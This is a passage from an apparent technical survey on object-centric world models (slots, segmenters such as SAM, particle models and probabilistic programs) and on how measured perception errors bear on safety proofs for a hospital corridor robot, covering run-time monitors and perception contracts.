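GOLeWM provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Without content contrast, its masks overlapped more and separated objects less clearly from the background in the published example, yet success on PushT fell only from 98.3% to 97.0%. The difference is four episodes in 300, based on one training run of each version, while three runs of the full model ranged from 93.3% to 98.3%. Removing the scene-vector predictor cut success to 56.0%. Donninelli and Panizon say that their runs do not establish whether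 mask quality and success are related.

### A cost that ignores how objects are divided

The planning cost itself can be completely blind to binding. Suppose the pusher's position is a single number $x$, the block's is $y$, and each has its own slot. The cost is then $(x-x_g)^2+(y-y_g)^2$. Now let a different encoder mix the two objects evenly:

$$s_1=\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2},\qquad s_2=\frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}$$

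If the pusher has to move from 1 to 3 and the block from 4 to 5, the cost with separate slots is $2^2+1^2=5$. With mixed slots, $s_1$ has to change by 2.12 and $s_2$ by 0.71, and the squares again add up to 5. The two costs are equal for any positions, so a planner with an accurate dynamics model would rank plans the same way with either set of slots.

The corridor checker would fail with these slots. If A stands at 0.8 m and B at 2.4 m, the mixed slots contain 2.26 and −1.13, and neither value alone determines A's or B's distance. Real encoders do not mix objects this neatly, and mixing may make the dynamics harder to learn. But the checker reads one slot at a time, whereas the cost sums over all of them.

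Splitting has a similar effect. If two slots store the block's position, the cost counts the block twice, which changes the priorities a little but not the goal. If the encoder puts a person in the background slot, the person does not affect the cost as long as that slot looks the same in the goal picture.

Frequent replanning can hide errors as well. Slot-MPC carries out only the first action of each plan and then replans from a new observation, so a robot can reach its goal even if its predictions for later steps were poor. PushT also tolerates some error, since an episode counts as a success if the pusher and the block together end up within 20 pixels of their targets and the block is within about 20 degrees of its target angle.

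### Prediction error and success can part ways

Success at a task does not show that a model's predictions are accurate in general. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) compared 55 world models, most of them built with controlled amounts of error in relevant and irrelevant parts of the state. Total prediction error was a weak guide to planning success. Two models had total errors within 1% of each other, but one succeeded 60 percentage points less often because more of its error affected decisions. A model can also have large errors that do not affect the task. If the task is to reach the lift, these may include errors about a visitor who happens not to stand in the way on the days of the test.

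*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tested four versions of a latent world model on long-range goals. The version with the largest one-step prediction error (0.829) reached 80% of its goals, and the one with the smallest (0.116) reached 26%. Success depended on whether the planner could use distances in the latent space as a guide. A version with an intermediate error (0.410) did worst, at 14%, so the paper overstates the pattern when it describes success as running inversely to prediction accuracy. With 50 episodes per version, the two lowest scores are hard to tell apart. Even so, an engineer who chose among these versions by success would have picked the one with the worst one-step predictions, and the checker depends on predictions.

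Success at some tasks is more informative than success at others. In SOLD's odd-one-out tasks, the policy cannot find the target unless the state lets it compare the colours of separate objects. The version without slots almost always failed. High success on these tasks is fair evidence that the state keeps objects apart, at least when they differ in colour. It does not show whether an object takes up one slot or two.

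### New shapes and close contact

In the robustness tests by Nazirjonov and colleagues, the slot model held up best when objects in PushT changed colour. Performance dropped only moderately for DINO-WM, which uses similar pretrained features without slots, but collapsed for LeWM, which learns its features from scratch. The pretrained features therefore seem to account for much of the robustness. A new background colour was hard for all three models.

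All three models failed when a square, an L or a plus sign replaced the round pusher, and a square, an L or an I replaced the T-shaped block. Nazirjonov and colleagues explain that a different shape moves differently when pushed. A model can have a perfect slot for the new block and still predict its motion wrongly. In *Slot-JEPA*'s version of the test, success fell from 92% to 58%, which was still the best result in that comparison. When an ordinary sequential predictor replaced the one with a memory, success was 40%.

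A corridor robot should never push anyone, so this failure may not carry over directly. But a similar failure can happen with somebody on crutches or in a wheelchair, who speeds up, turns and stops differently from the walking staff in the training data. The model's mask of that person may be perfect even when its prediction for two seconds ahead is wrong.

Encoders can fail on new situations too. Mosbach and colleagues trained SOLD's encoder on random robot movements, which hardly ever lift a block off the table. When they froze the encoder after this training, blocks dissolved in its reconstructions as the robot lifted them, so the researchers had to keep training it on the robot's later experience. Vakhitov and colleagues also trained their encoder on random movements but left it frozen. A hospital that freezes its encoder before approval, so that the audited model stays the same, would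 need training video that covers rare events such as falls.

The most worrying failure for a distance rule appears in a model that represents objects as particles with an explicit position, size and appearance. Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) found in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* that the model generally reconstructed images better than DreamerV3 and predicted them about as well. Policies that used it learned to reach for a cube but had trouble grasping and lifting it, and they ended up performing worse than DreamerV3's.

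To find out why, Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments at which the robot arm touched the object. The object's position, size and appearance values began to change up to ten frames before contact, so the arm's being nearby was enough to disturb them. They suspect that this disturbance causes the poor grasping, but they have not shown this by removing the disturbance, and each policy had only two training runs. If slots behave the same way, readouts would become less accurate when two people, or a person and a trolley, come close together. An auditor can test for this by plotting readout error against the distance between objects.

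### Safety Gym without the safety score

Safety Gym is the most like the corridor of all these tests. In it, a simulated robot with a forward-facing camera drives to a goal or presses the right button while avoiding obstacles, some of which move. Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, tested STICA on eight Safety Gym tasks. STICA learns slots and dynamics from scratch, and its policy estimates how likely each slot is to matter for the next action.

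STICA had a mean score of 12.38, compared with 10.20 for DreamerV3 and 8.39 for TWM, the undivided model it builds on. Its lead was largest where the robot has to find one button among many. On PointGoal1, a simpler task with fewer objects, DreamerV3 scored 19.13 and STICA scored 13.63.

These scores don't measure safety. Safety Gym normally reports a reward for progress and a separate cost for collisions and other violations. Nishimoto and Matsubara leave out the cost because they aimed to build a better world model and policy. A robot that clipped an obstacle on its way to the goal could therefore score as well as one that went around it. The published results don't show whether STICA hits fewer obstacles than DreamerV3.

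The score is also weak evidence about the slots. In tests on two of the tasks, replacing only the world model's undivided state with slots brought a marginal gain. Most of the improvement came from the policy and value networks, especially their estimates of which slots matter. In one sequence, a purple cube leaves the picture and a blue circle then appears in a different slot. Nishimoto and Matsubara say this is not a problem because slots have no order. That is true for their policy, but a rule that relies on a slot to track "the same person" would fail.

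### How few objects these tasks contain

The scenes are much emptier than a hospital corridor at visiting time.

| Task | What the scene contains | Slots |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | One moving dot, walls | 2 |
| PushT | A pusher, a block, a goal marker | 4 |
| OGBench-Cube | A robot arm, a cube | 3 or 4 |
| SOLD's tasks | A robot arm, one to five coloured objects | Three for the robot, about one for each object |
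| Safety Gym | A goal or several buttons, obstacles | 5 |

Only one object moves in Two-Room, so the model cannot merge two moving objects however badly it divides the scene. PushT has two moving objects, which differ in shape, size and colour. The designers also chose the number of slots for each task in advance. Donninelli and Panizon list scenes in which objects become hidden, or vary in number and identity, as future work.

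Of these tasks, Safety Gym is most like a corridor full of people in the same uniform, because it has several identical obstacles that move by themselves. It would be a good task for counting merged slots and identity switches, since the simulator records where every obstacle is. The same recordings would also include the collision costs, so one experiment could test whether a robot with better-bound slots collides less often.

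## Choosing between learned slots, segmentation models and other units

Neither planning with a world model nor the corridor checker requires slots. The $x$ in "for every object $x$" could range over outlines from a segmentation model, which is trained on outlines that people drew. It could also range over particles with explicit coordinates, image patches, or the contents of a 3D scene that a program infers from the image. Whichever units an engineer chooses have to include every person near the robot, and the world model has to be able to predict those units.

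### The case against learned slots

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case against slots. It argues that segmentation models have largely achieved the original aim of slot research, a separate representation for each object. It first tests two segmentation models on computer-generated still images from MOVi-C and MOVi-E. Neither model had trained on MOVi. HQES (High-Quality Entity Segmentation) learned from 151,000 labelled photographs, and SAM (Meta's Segment Anything Model) learned from 11 million images.

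| Model | MOVi-C, FG-ARI | MOVi-C, mBO | MOVi-E, FG-ARI | MOVi-E, mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 66.9% | 43.6% | 67.6% | 26.4% |
| DINOSAUR | 67.0% | 34.5% | 71.1% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuned DINOSAUR | 73.3% | 44.2% | 71.1% | 29.9% |
| HQES | 79.3% | 65.4% | 87.2% | 63.8% |
| SAM | 79.7% | 73.5% | 84.7% | 69.7% |

On MOVi-E, both segmenters have more than twice the mBO of the best slot model. Their lead in FG-ARI is smaller, about 6 points on MOVi-C and up to 16 on MOVi-E. FG-ARI ignores the background, so much of the difference in mBO probably comes from slot masks that are coarse or spill over the edges of objects. The larger FG-ARI gap on MOVi-E suggests that slots also make more grouping errors in crowded scenes. Even QASA's mBO of 39.1% on MOVi-E is far below either segmenter's.

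Rubinstein and colleagues then turn each mask into a vector. They paint everything outside the mask grey, crop the picture to a square around the object and enlarge the square to full size. They run each cut-out separately through an ordinary image encoder, usually CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

This removes one source of leakage, because pixels outside the mask never reach the encoder. A nurse's vector contains nothing about the trolley beside her unless her mask includes part of it. But cropping and enlarging also erase her position and size in the image, so the checker would have to get her distance from the mask and a depth sensor.

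Rubinstein and colleagues tested whether the cut-outs are useful by classifying pictures with misleading backgrounds, such as water birds on land. Their system makes a cut-out for every mask, picks one as the main object and classifies only that one. The table compares two ways of picking. One takes the cut-out for which a group of classifiers gives the most certain prediction, and the other takes the cut-out for which the correct label gets the highest probability. The slot masks come from the fine-tuned DINOSAUR. The Waterbirds figure is accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background.

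| Masks | How the system picks one | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole image) | – | 83.6% | 91.9% | 17.6% |
| Slots | Certainty | 83.8% | 84.0% | 52.4% |
| HQES | Certainty | 86.8% | 88.6% | 60.4% |
| Slots | Correct label | 92.1% | 93.8% | 57.7% |
| HQES | Correct label | 96.0% | 95.2% | 68.0% |

Only the rows that pick by certainty describe a usable system, because a real system does not know the correct label. In those rows, cutting out objects greatly raises accuracy on ImageNet-D, which puts objects in odd places (plates in a swimming pool, for example), but lowers it on ImageNet-9. Rubinstein and colleagues include the last two rows to separate the quality of the masks from the difficulty of picking one, and they say that picking remains a challenge. HQES masks beat slot masks in every column with either method.

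The corridor checker's rule covers everyone, so it doesn't have to pick a main object. It does have to classify every cut-out as a person or not, including one that shows only an arm behind a trolley. It would also need different clean-up rules. Rubinstein and colleagues remove backgrounds by deleting any mask that covers at least six of eight points around the edge of the image (the four corners and the middles of the four sides). That could also delete a person standing right in front of the robot's camera.

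### Segmenters and trackers on video

Still images cannot show whether a unit stays with the same person. *Can Unsupervised Segmentation Reduce Annotation Costs for Video Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) explains that the original SAM works only on images, while SAM 2 also works on video. Both need a prompt, such as a point, a box or a rough mask, to indicate what to outline. In a corridor, another component would have to supply a new prompt whenever someone stepped out of a doorway.

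*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) removes much of this difficulty. It combines a detector with a tracker that keeps a memory of earlier frames. It accepts a short noun phrase as a prompt, so an engineer could enter "person" and receive a tracked mask for each person the model finds. The paper reports that the model doubles the accuracy of existing systems at this task in both images and video. With this approach, one model would give the checker both the list of objects and the predicate $\mathrm{person}(x)$. However, someone the model does not recognise as a person gets no mask, whereas a segmenter that outlines everything might still provide one for the nearest-point rule.

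SAM 3's doubling is relative to other systems that find things by name, so it does not show how far SAM 3 is ahead of slots. The closest evidence on real video is the KITTI driving test by Paudel and colleagues, where a tracker trained on labelled boxes recovered identities after occlusions far more often than the better slot model did. That test had few cases and involved cars instead of people. An auditor can compare both kinds of model for a particular corridor by running them on the same labelled footage and counting missed people, merged people and identity switches.

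Trackers make identity errors too. *Learning to Reason with Persistent Object States for Video Instance Segmentation* (2026) adds a step to an existing video segmenter that checks which candidate in the new frame belongs to which stored object, and carries forward only verified matches. The need for this step suggests that segmenters don't keep identities reliably on their own.

### Labels, parts and unfamiliar views

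Slot researchers have traditionally objected to segmenters because they need labels. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, recall that the field set out to find objects without supervision, and they compare only methods that do so. Rubinstein and colleagues reply that there is no reason to refuse labels that already exist. For a safety audit, I expect the labels to help.

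The people who outlined objects in the training images had to decide what counts as one object, and a hospital can check that decision against its own rule. The hospital also doesn't have to relabel millions of images unless its corridors look very different from those in the training images.

According to *Exploring SAM Supervision for Fine-Grained UAV Target Segmentation under Data Scarcity* (2026), SAM models applied directly to drone images often produce inaccurate or fragmented masks, because the objects are small and the backgrounds complex. A robot with a camera at knee height also has an unusual view, mostly of legs and trolley wheels.

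Another objection is that labels teach a single notion of an object, without levels of part and whole. *UnSAMv2* (2025) points out that when a click could mean either a part or the whole, SAM returns up to three masks for the user to choose from. A robot has no user to make that choice. If its engineer always takes the largest mask, the mask for a nurse may include her trolley, while the smallest may cover only her sleeve. *UnSAMv2* also argues that training on human-drawn masks does not teach SAM how parts relate to wholes, and proposes learning this from unlabelled images.

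Slots do not solve this problem either, because reconstruction gives designers no control over what a model treats as an object or a part, as Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) note in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*. They built two slot models with separate levels for objects and parts, and tested them on PACO, a set of photographs with labelled parts. The better model located only 2.2% of the parts at an overlap threshold of one half. When it found both a part and the object it belonged to, it linked them correctly 96% of the time, but that covered only 0.7% of all labelled parts. A noun phrase such as "person" gives an engineer more control than either slot model does.

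Neither segmentation models nor Slot Attention predicts motion, so an engineer has to add a dynamics model to either one.

### World models on segmented objects

OC-STORM is a world model that gets its objects from a segmenter. In *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) mark the important objects in about six to twelve frames of a video game. A frozen video segmenter, SAM 2 or the similar Cutie, then tracks those objects and produces a vector for each. A transformer predicts the next vectors, much as in slot models, but it also receives a small version of the whole picture.

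On 26 Atari games, this raised the mean score from 114% of human performance to 135%, compared with the same world model without objects. The median hardly changed (42.5% to 43.8%). Most of the gain came from the 13 games in which the segmenter could find every relevant object, where the mean rose from 148% to 186%. In the other 13, the mean rose from 81% to 83%.

SAM 2 segments video better than Cutie on benchmarks, but agents that played using SAM 2's vectors averaged 125%, ten points less than those that used Cutie's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that SAM 2's vectors are used to classify objects and may lose information about position. An auditor who replaces slots with a segmenter's vectors therefore still has to test what those vectors contain.

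OC-STORM would have three problems in a corridor. The user has to set the number of objects for each game. Both segmenters may fail when a scene contains identical objects, as it would with nurses in uniform. When the segmenter finds nothing, OC-STORM sets the object's vector to zero, so a missed person and an absent one get the same vector. Zhang and colleagues also keep the whole picture as an input because object vectors represent walls and open space poorly.

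Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Dyn-O*, use a segmenter only to teach a slot model. Early in training, SAM 2's masks restrict each slot to the patches of one object. After $u$ of $U$ training updates, the probability of leaving out the mask is

$$\frac{\log(1+u)}{\log(1+U)}$$

In a run of 200,000 updates, the model works without masks 62% of the time after the first 2,000 and 94% of the time at the halfway point. By the end, it no longer needs the segmenter.

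Dyn-O kept a little under half of the improvement from masks after it stopped using them. Averaged over four games, FG-ARI was 0.33 for slots that never had masks, 0.51 for Dyn-O and 0.74 for a version that kept using masks. In one of the games, Starpilot, Dyn-O kept none of the improvement (0.47, against 0.49 without masks).

Wang and colleagues remove the masks because running SAM 2 at every step would take too much computation. Zhang and colleagues, however, say both of their segmenters can process high-resolution video in real time on one consumer graphics card. Both can be true because a simulated game can run through millions of steps much faster than real time. A robot that needs a few images a second can probably keep running the segmenter, and judging by the figures above, it probably should.

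Dyn-O's predictions looked better than those of DreamerV3 and those of a version that used 196 patches instead of slots. In one game, simple probes on its slots placed objects in the correct tenth of the picture's width 92% of the time. With the corridor camera, a tenth of the width is 20 cm at a distance of one metre. The "correct" positions in that test came from SAM, and a closely related model had guided Dyn-O's training, so an audit set up this way could miss any mistake that the two models share. The reference labels should therefore come from people or from a different kind of sensor.

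### Particles with explicit positions

Getting a position from a slot takes a trained readout, but the Latent Particle World Model (LPWM) stores position separately. Daniel, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Particle World Models*, divide the image into patches and give each patch one particle with these parts:

- two coordinates in the image
- a width and a height
- a depth value
- a transparency between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully visible)
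- a vector for the appearance of the area around it

A small network produces a heat map for each patch, and the average position under that map is the first estimate of a particle's coordinates. A second network corrects the estimate and adds size and transparency. The decoder draws every particle at its estimated position and size, so these numbers directly affect the picture. The method doesn't need labels.

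The depth value determines which particle the decoder draws in front. Daniel and colleagues say that it need not correspond to physical depth, so the checker would still need another source for distance in metres.

LPWM is one of the few models here with prediction results on real video. These were scored by Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of predicted and real videos, with lower scores being better. On Bridge, a set of robot recordings with language instructions, LPWM scored 47.8, compared with 146.9 for a similar model that used patches. On BAIR, another set of robot recordings, the two models were nearly equal (163.9 and 164.4). Such scores measure how realistic the videos look, so a model can score well and still put a person in the wrong place.

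Each particle can move only within a region around its original patch, and when it reaches the limit, its features pass to nearby particles. A nurse who walks across the picture is therefore represented by a succession of particles, and by several at once if she is close to the camera. The nearest-point rule can still work in this case, but a rule about counts or about "the same person" would need a further step to group and track the particles. LPWM also depends on recordings with little camera movement, so for now it is unsuitable for a robot that drives.

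### Leaving the patches undivided

DINO-WM, which predicts patch features without grouping them, plans about as well as the best slot models on PushT and nearly as robustly when colours change. The checker could use such patches directly. Let $\hat p(z_n)$ be true if a readout classifies patch $n$ as part of a person, and let $d_n$ be the distance to the nearest point in that patch. The rule becomes

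$$\Box\,\forall n\,\bigl(\hat p(z_n)\rightarrow d_n\ge 1\bigr)$$

A patch readout labels nurse A's patches separately from her trolley's, so a merged slot labelled "trolley" cannot hide her. It can still mislabel individual patches, especially along her outline. For future steps, the model would also have to predict distance. The formula cannot count people or track one of them.

Patches also keep more information than slots. Singh and colleagues connected different image encoders to language models and asked questions about photographs. With the larger of their two language models, DINOv2 patches answered 61.8% of questions correctly on GQA, which tests objects and their relations, and the best slot model answered 58.3%. On POPE, which asks whether a particular object is present, the scores were 83.3% and 82.7%. With seven vectors to DINOv2's 196, the slot model lost very little information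 about which objects were present and somewhat more about the details. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also found patches slightly ahead of their best slots on GQA, 49.3% to 48.6%.

The price of patches is that an answer can depend on any part of the image. The same is true of slots when a large network reads all of them together. Singh and colleagues propose a score that gives credit only if the correct answer comes from the correct place:

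$$\mathrm{AwGA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i=y_i]\;\mathrm{IoU}(M_i,G_i)$$

Here $G_i$ is the true mask of the objects that question $i$ is about, and $M_i$ combines the masks of the slots that most affected the answer. A correct answer scores 0.5 if these masks overlap by half, and 0 if the answer came from a slot on the opposite wall. An auditor could score the checker's alarms the same way, using the true mask of the person who was too close.

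Neither unit leads in both the Dyn-O and the Causal-JEPA comparisons, but slots are much cheaper to plan with.

### Inferring a 3D scene with a program

Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss a more explicit alternative, in which a probabilistic program describes how scenes arise and how they produce images. For the corridor, the program would choose a number of people at random, place them on the floor, give them shapes and draw what the camera would see. Inference works backwards from a real image:

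$$p(\text{scene}\mid\text{image})\propto p(\text{image}\mid\text{scene})\;p(\text{scene})$$

Suppose the camera shows one wide blue shape. Before processing the image, the program assigns a probability of 0.7 to one person and 0.3 to two people standing close together. A shape this wide has a probability of 0.02 with one person and 0.2 with two. Multiplying the probabilities for each case gives 0.014 and 0.06, so the probability of two people is 0.06/0.074, or 81%. A slot model that merged the pair would report one object, but this program's output shows that there are probably two, so the checker can apply the rule to both.

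The program's state consists of people at positions in metres, and someone behind a trolley can stay in the scene when the camera cannot see her. Experts can also read the program, as the higher levels of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale require. But someone has to write it, including shapes and movements for people who bend, sit and carry things. If the program has no description of a wheelchair, inference will settle on the wrong explanation that fits best, perhaps with high confidence. The search through possible scenes may also be too slow to run several times a second.

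### Matching the unit to the rule

For the basic one-metre rule, the evidence favours finding people in the current image with a segmenter or a patch readout and measuring their distance with a depth sensor. A rule that depends on recognising the same person over time also needs a tracker, tested on people in matching uniforms. Slots are most useful for prediction, because rolling a few vectors forward takes little compute. If the robot uses both slots and a segmenter, the checker can match slots to segmented people and flag anyone who has no slot of their own.

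| Unit | Object coverage | Stable identity | Readable state | Need for labels | Evidence on real video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned slots | Often split or merged, and limited by the number of slots | Weak after long occlusions | Needs a readout for each property | For readouts only | Grouping and tracking scores, low in crowded scenes |
| Slots taught by a segmenter (Dyn-O) | Better than untaught slots in three of four games | Not measured | Needs readouts | Masks from a trained segmenter | None; games and rendered scenes |
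| Segmenter with tracker (SAM 3, OC-STORM) | Best on synthetic still images | Better than slots for cars on KITTI; identical objects cause errors | Mask, and class with SAM 3; distance needs a sensor | Many labelled images, already collected, plus a few frames for OC-STORM | Video results for SAM 3; OC-STORM tested on games and simulated robots |
| Particles (LPWM) | One particle per patch, so a person may cover several | Particles pass objects on to their neighbours | Image position and size, but not distance | None for training | Realistic predictions when the camera hardly moves |
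| Patch features (DINO-WM) | Every patch, with no grouping | None | Needs a readout for each patch | For readouts only | Planning results come from simulation |
| Probabilistic program | Whatever its author described | Part of the scene, if inference is correct | Positions in metres | Hand-written shapes and assumptions | No comparison with slots in the studies above |

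## Turning measured slot errors into a safety claim

Suppose the corridor robot's checker approves a ten-second drive towards the lift. Its approval protects the people in the corridor only if three statements are true:

1. The formula holds in the model. In every future the model allows, each slot that the readout classifies as a person stays at least one metre from the robot.
2. The slots match the objects. Each person near the robot has a slot that yields the class "person" and roughly the right distance.
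3. The forecast matches the world. People end up roughly where the model predicted.

A proof covers only the first statement. It stays valid even if the model has merged nurses A and B, or if A turns round when the model predicted she would keep walking.

The auditor has to measure how often the slots and the forecasts are wrong. These measurements combine easily with a proof that leaves room for error, meaning one that keeps the robot a metre away even if slots and forecasts are off by a stated margin. A violation then requires an error larger than its margin, so

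$$P(\text{violation})\le P(\text{slot error too large})+P(\text{forecast error too large})$$

A hospital that accepts one violation in 1,000 trips could allow each kind of error in one trip in 2,000, even if the two kinds tend to occur together.

### What the published error rates imply

In Moon and colleagues' tests on real video, the better model gave only 30.3% of objects a slot with an IoU of at least 0.5. If each person in the corridor had the same chance of getting such a slot, and errors were independent, the model would cover all three people in a scene with probability $0.303^3\approx0.028$.

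Slot errors for different people are probably not independent. Moon and colleagues show a video in which SlotContrast put different people of similar appearance in the same slot. Two people who share a slot in one frame are likely to fail the test together, and poor light affects everyone in view. Without independence, the probability of covering all three people could be anything from 0 to 0.303. Even at 0.303, at least one person lacks a well-fitting slot about 70% of the time, so the verdict here doesn't depend on assuming independence.

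The independence assumption matters more when error rates are low and one sensor backs up another. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation: if two components each fail at most once in $n$ cases, independently, both fail together at most once in $n^2$. If a slot model and a laser scanner each miss 1% of people, both would miss 0.01% of people if their errors were independent, but 1% if they always missed the same people. A camera and a laser probably fail for different reasons, but a slot model and a segmenter that use the same camera can both fail because of glare.

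An overlap threshold is only a stand-in for the error that matters, so the figure of 0.028 is not the probability of a safe drive. A slot can miss the threshold and still trigger the alarm, or pass it and still give the wrong distance. At thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, where recall was 52.2% and 7.3%, the same calculation gives 0.14 and 0.0004. The result changes by a factor of more than 300 depending on the threshold, which nobody chose for safety. A more useful measurement is how often a person stands within a metre and the checker raises no alarm.

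Errors also add up over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most 0.01 per step, Dalrymple and colleagues' bound over 100 steps is $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$. At ten steps a second, that covers ten seconds of driving. Many model errors are harmless, so the robot won't necessarily cause harm in the other 63% of cases, but the proof doesn't cover them. A bound of 0.99 over the same 100 steps needs an error probability of about 0.0001 per step.

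Multiplying the chances of success at each step requires an upper limit on the chance of an error at each step *given that none has happened yet*. If the auditor knows only the overall error rate $\epsilon$ at each step, the chance of completing $n$ steps without an error is at least $1-n\epsilon$. For 100 steps, this lower limit is 0 when $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and 0.99 when it is 0.0001.

If a test finds no errors in $m$ independent trials, the error rate is below about $3/m$ with 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 trials without an error. The camera records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, but neighbouring frames show the same people in almost the same positions, so they are not independent. The auditor should count separate encounters instead.

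Benchmark averages are also a poor measure of the worst case. If 1% of the people in a test set use wheelchairs, a model that never detects wheelchair users can still detect 99% of the people.

### Treating unexplained regions as obstacles

The robot depends less on complete slots if it drives only where it has positive evidence of free floor. It then treats anything the model cannot explain as a possible obstacle.

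Slot masks alone cannot reveal such regions, because Slot Attention divides every patch fully among the slots. Reconstruction error might reveal them, and *Do You Know the Way?* (2025) describes outdoor robots that use it. In one method, an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, trains only on ground the robot has already crossed. It rebuilds unfamiliar ground badly, so the robot avoids that ground. The paper warns that such methods can be too cautious, because unfamiliar ground may be passable. A new floor covering could stop the hospital robot for the same reason.

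The opposite mistake, in which the background slot absorbs A, is more dangerous. The decoder may still reconstruct her well, especially after training on videos full of nurses, so low reconstruction error doesn't show that a patch is free floor. A depth sensor is a better test because the robot can treat every point above the floor as an obstacle unless something identifies it. This only works if the sensor detects the point, which glass doors can prevent.

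To test the rule, an auditor needs objects the model has never encountered. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road datasets, describes several that contain such objects. In one, RoadAnomaly21, the unexpected objects fill from 0.5% to 40% of the image. A corridor version could include a dropped sheet, a child on a scooter and a person lying on the floor.

### Stopping when slots split, vanish or jump

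A run-time monitor checks a perception system's output for inconsistencies while the robot is moving. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor for a logic that, like STPL, can refer to "every object" and compare boxes between frames. The paper connects the monitor to a driving simulator, an object detector and a tracker.

One of their rules resembles the STPL check for cars that suddenly appear. It requires any object detected away from the edges of the image with confidence above 0.8 to have been detected in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. Another rule catches jumps by requiring an object's old box to cover at least 30% of its new one.

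The published formula for jumps contains a mistake. For each object $x$ in the current frame, it requires some object $y$ in the previous frame such that

$$x=y\;\rightarrow\;\mathrm{overlap}(x,y)\ge0.3$$

Any other object in the previous frame satisfies the implication vacuously, because $x=y$ is false for that object. With two people in view, the rule would pass no matter how far a box jumped. Replacing the arrow with "and" fixes this. An auditor should therefore test every monitor on a few deliberate errors before trusting it.

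At ten frames a second, the corrected rule lets a person 40 cm wide move 28 cm sideways between frames, or 2.8 m/s, before the monitor reacts. Normal walking stays below this limit, but a slot that switches between two people half a metre apart exceeds it. The threshold would have to allow for the robot turning, which shifts every box at once.

With ten objects in view, each check took about half a millisecond. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured speed but did not report how many perception errors the monitor caught. They also left to future work the rules about segmented regions that slot masks would require.

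For slots, the monitor could stop the robot in three situations:

- A person's slot suddenly loses much of its area to a neighbouring slot, although nobody new has come into view.
- A person's slot vanishes in the middle of the picture.
- A slot's mask jumps further than a person could move in one frame.

If the model merges A and B from the moment they appear, none of these checks detects the error. False alarms are also a problem, because a monitor that raises one in every 1,000 frames would stop the robot every 100 seconds on average.

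Stopping also takes space. If the monitor needs three frames to react and the brakes slow the robot by 1 m/s every second, then at 1 m/s the robot travels 0.3 m before braking and 0.5 m while braking. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a backup system with a smaller specification and a world model that assumes less. The corridor robot could use a laser scanner connected directly to the brakes as its backup.

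### Proving safety under a stated error bound

Perception contracts, developed by Sayan Mitra and colleagues, separate what an engineer can prove about a robot from what only testing can support. A contract $M$ lists, for each true state $x$, the outputs $M(x)$ that the perception system may produce. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, require two conditions for every state $x$ in a set $R$ of safe states:

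$$\text{conformance: } h(x,e)\in M(x)\qquad\text{correctness: } f(x,g(y))\in R\ \text{ for all } y\in M(x)$$

Here $h$ is the perception system, $e$ stands for conditions such as lighting, $g$ is the controller and $f$ gives the next state. Conformance means the perception system stays within its permitted errors. Correctness means the robot remains in $R$ whichever permitted error occurs.

Suppose the contract for the corridor says that distance readings are off by at most 0.3 m. If the robot starts to brake at a reading of 2.1 m, a person standing still is at least 1.8 m away. The robot needs 0.8 m to stop, which leaves at least one metre between them. If the person may walk towards the robot at up to 2 m/s, she can cover another 2.6 m in the 1.3 seconds it takes to stop, so to keep the same gap it would have to start braking at a reading of 4.7 m. An engineer can prove all this from the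 equations of motion, but only tests can show that readings stay within 0.3 m for every position and every kind of light.

No reasonable margin covers a person whom the background slot has absorbed, or the distance error of a merged slot. The contract must therefore also require every person within, say, five metres to have at least one slot that the readout classifies as a person.

According to Miao and colleagues, earlier contracts helped verify lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies them to automated landing by camera. These contracts start from the true state, which a robot doesn't know while it is moving. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract. They estimate all the states that could have produced a given reading, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one.

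Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cars that follow another vehicle. The original system violated its safety requirement in 45 scenarios. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them (73%), and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. They think the correction failed in the other 12 because the estimated set did not always contain the true state, which is a failure of conformance.

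Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a network to draw an ellipsoid around the likely position of a landing pad. The true position lay outside the ellipsoid in fewer than 0.2% of test cases, and a quadcopter that used the ellipsoids landed safely where a baseline failed. The pad was much easier to find than people are, because it carried a marker designed for cameras. Even so, if errors are independent, an error rate of 0.2% per reading gives a lower bound of only 0.82 on the probability that 100 readings are all correct.

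The error bound can also change while a system runs. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves safety once for a whole range of bounds, so that tighter ones can be inserted as measurements come in. In one example, a train starts with a cautious estimate of how well its brakes work and may run closer to its stopping point as the estimate improves. The example assumes that measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a known spread. Slot errors are unlikely to do so, since a merge can change a distance by metres from one frame to the next.

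*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) comes closest to a proof built object by object. Its method divides an image into meaningful parts, calculates how much each pixel can change as each part moves, and combines the results into guaranteed limits on where the system can go. The experiments cover simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. To use this method, a slot model would first have to find the parts correctly.

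### Calibrating margins on held-out data

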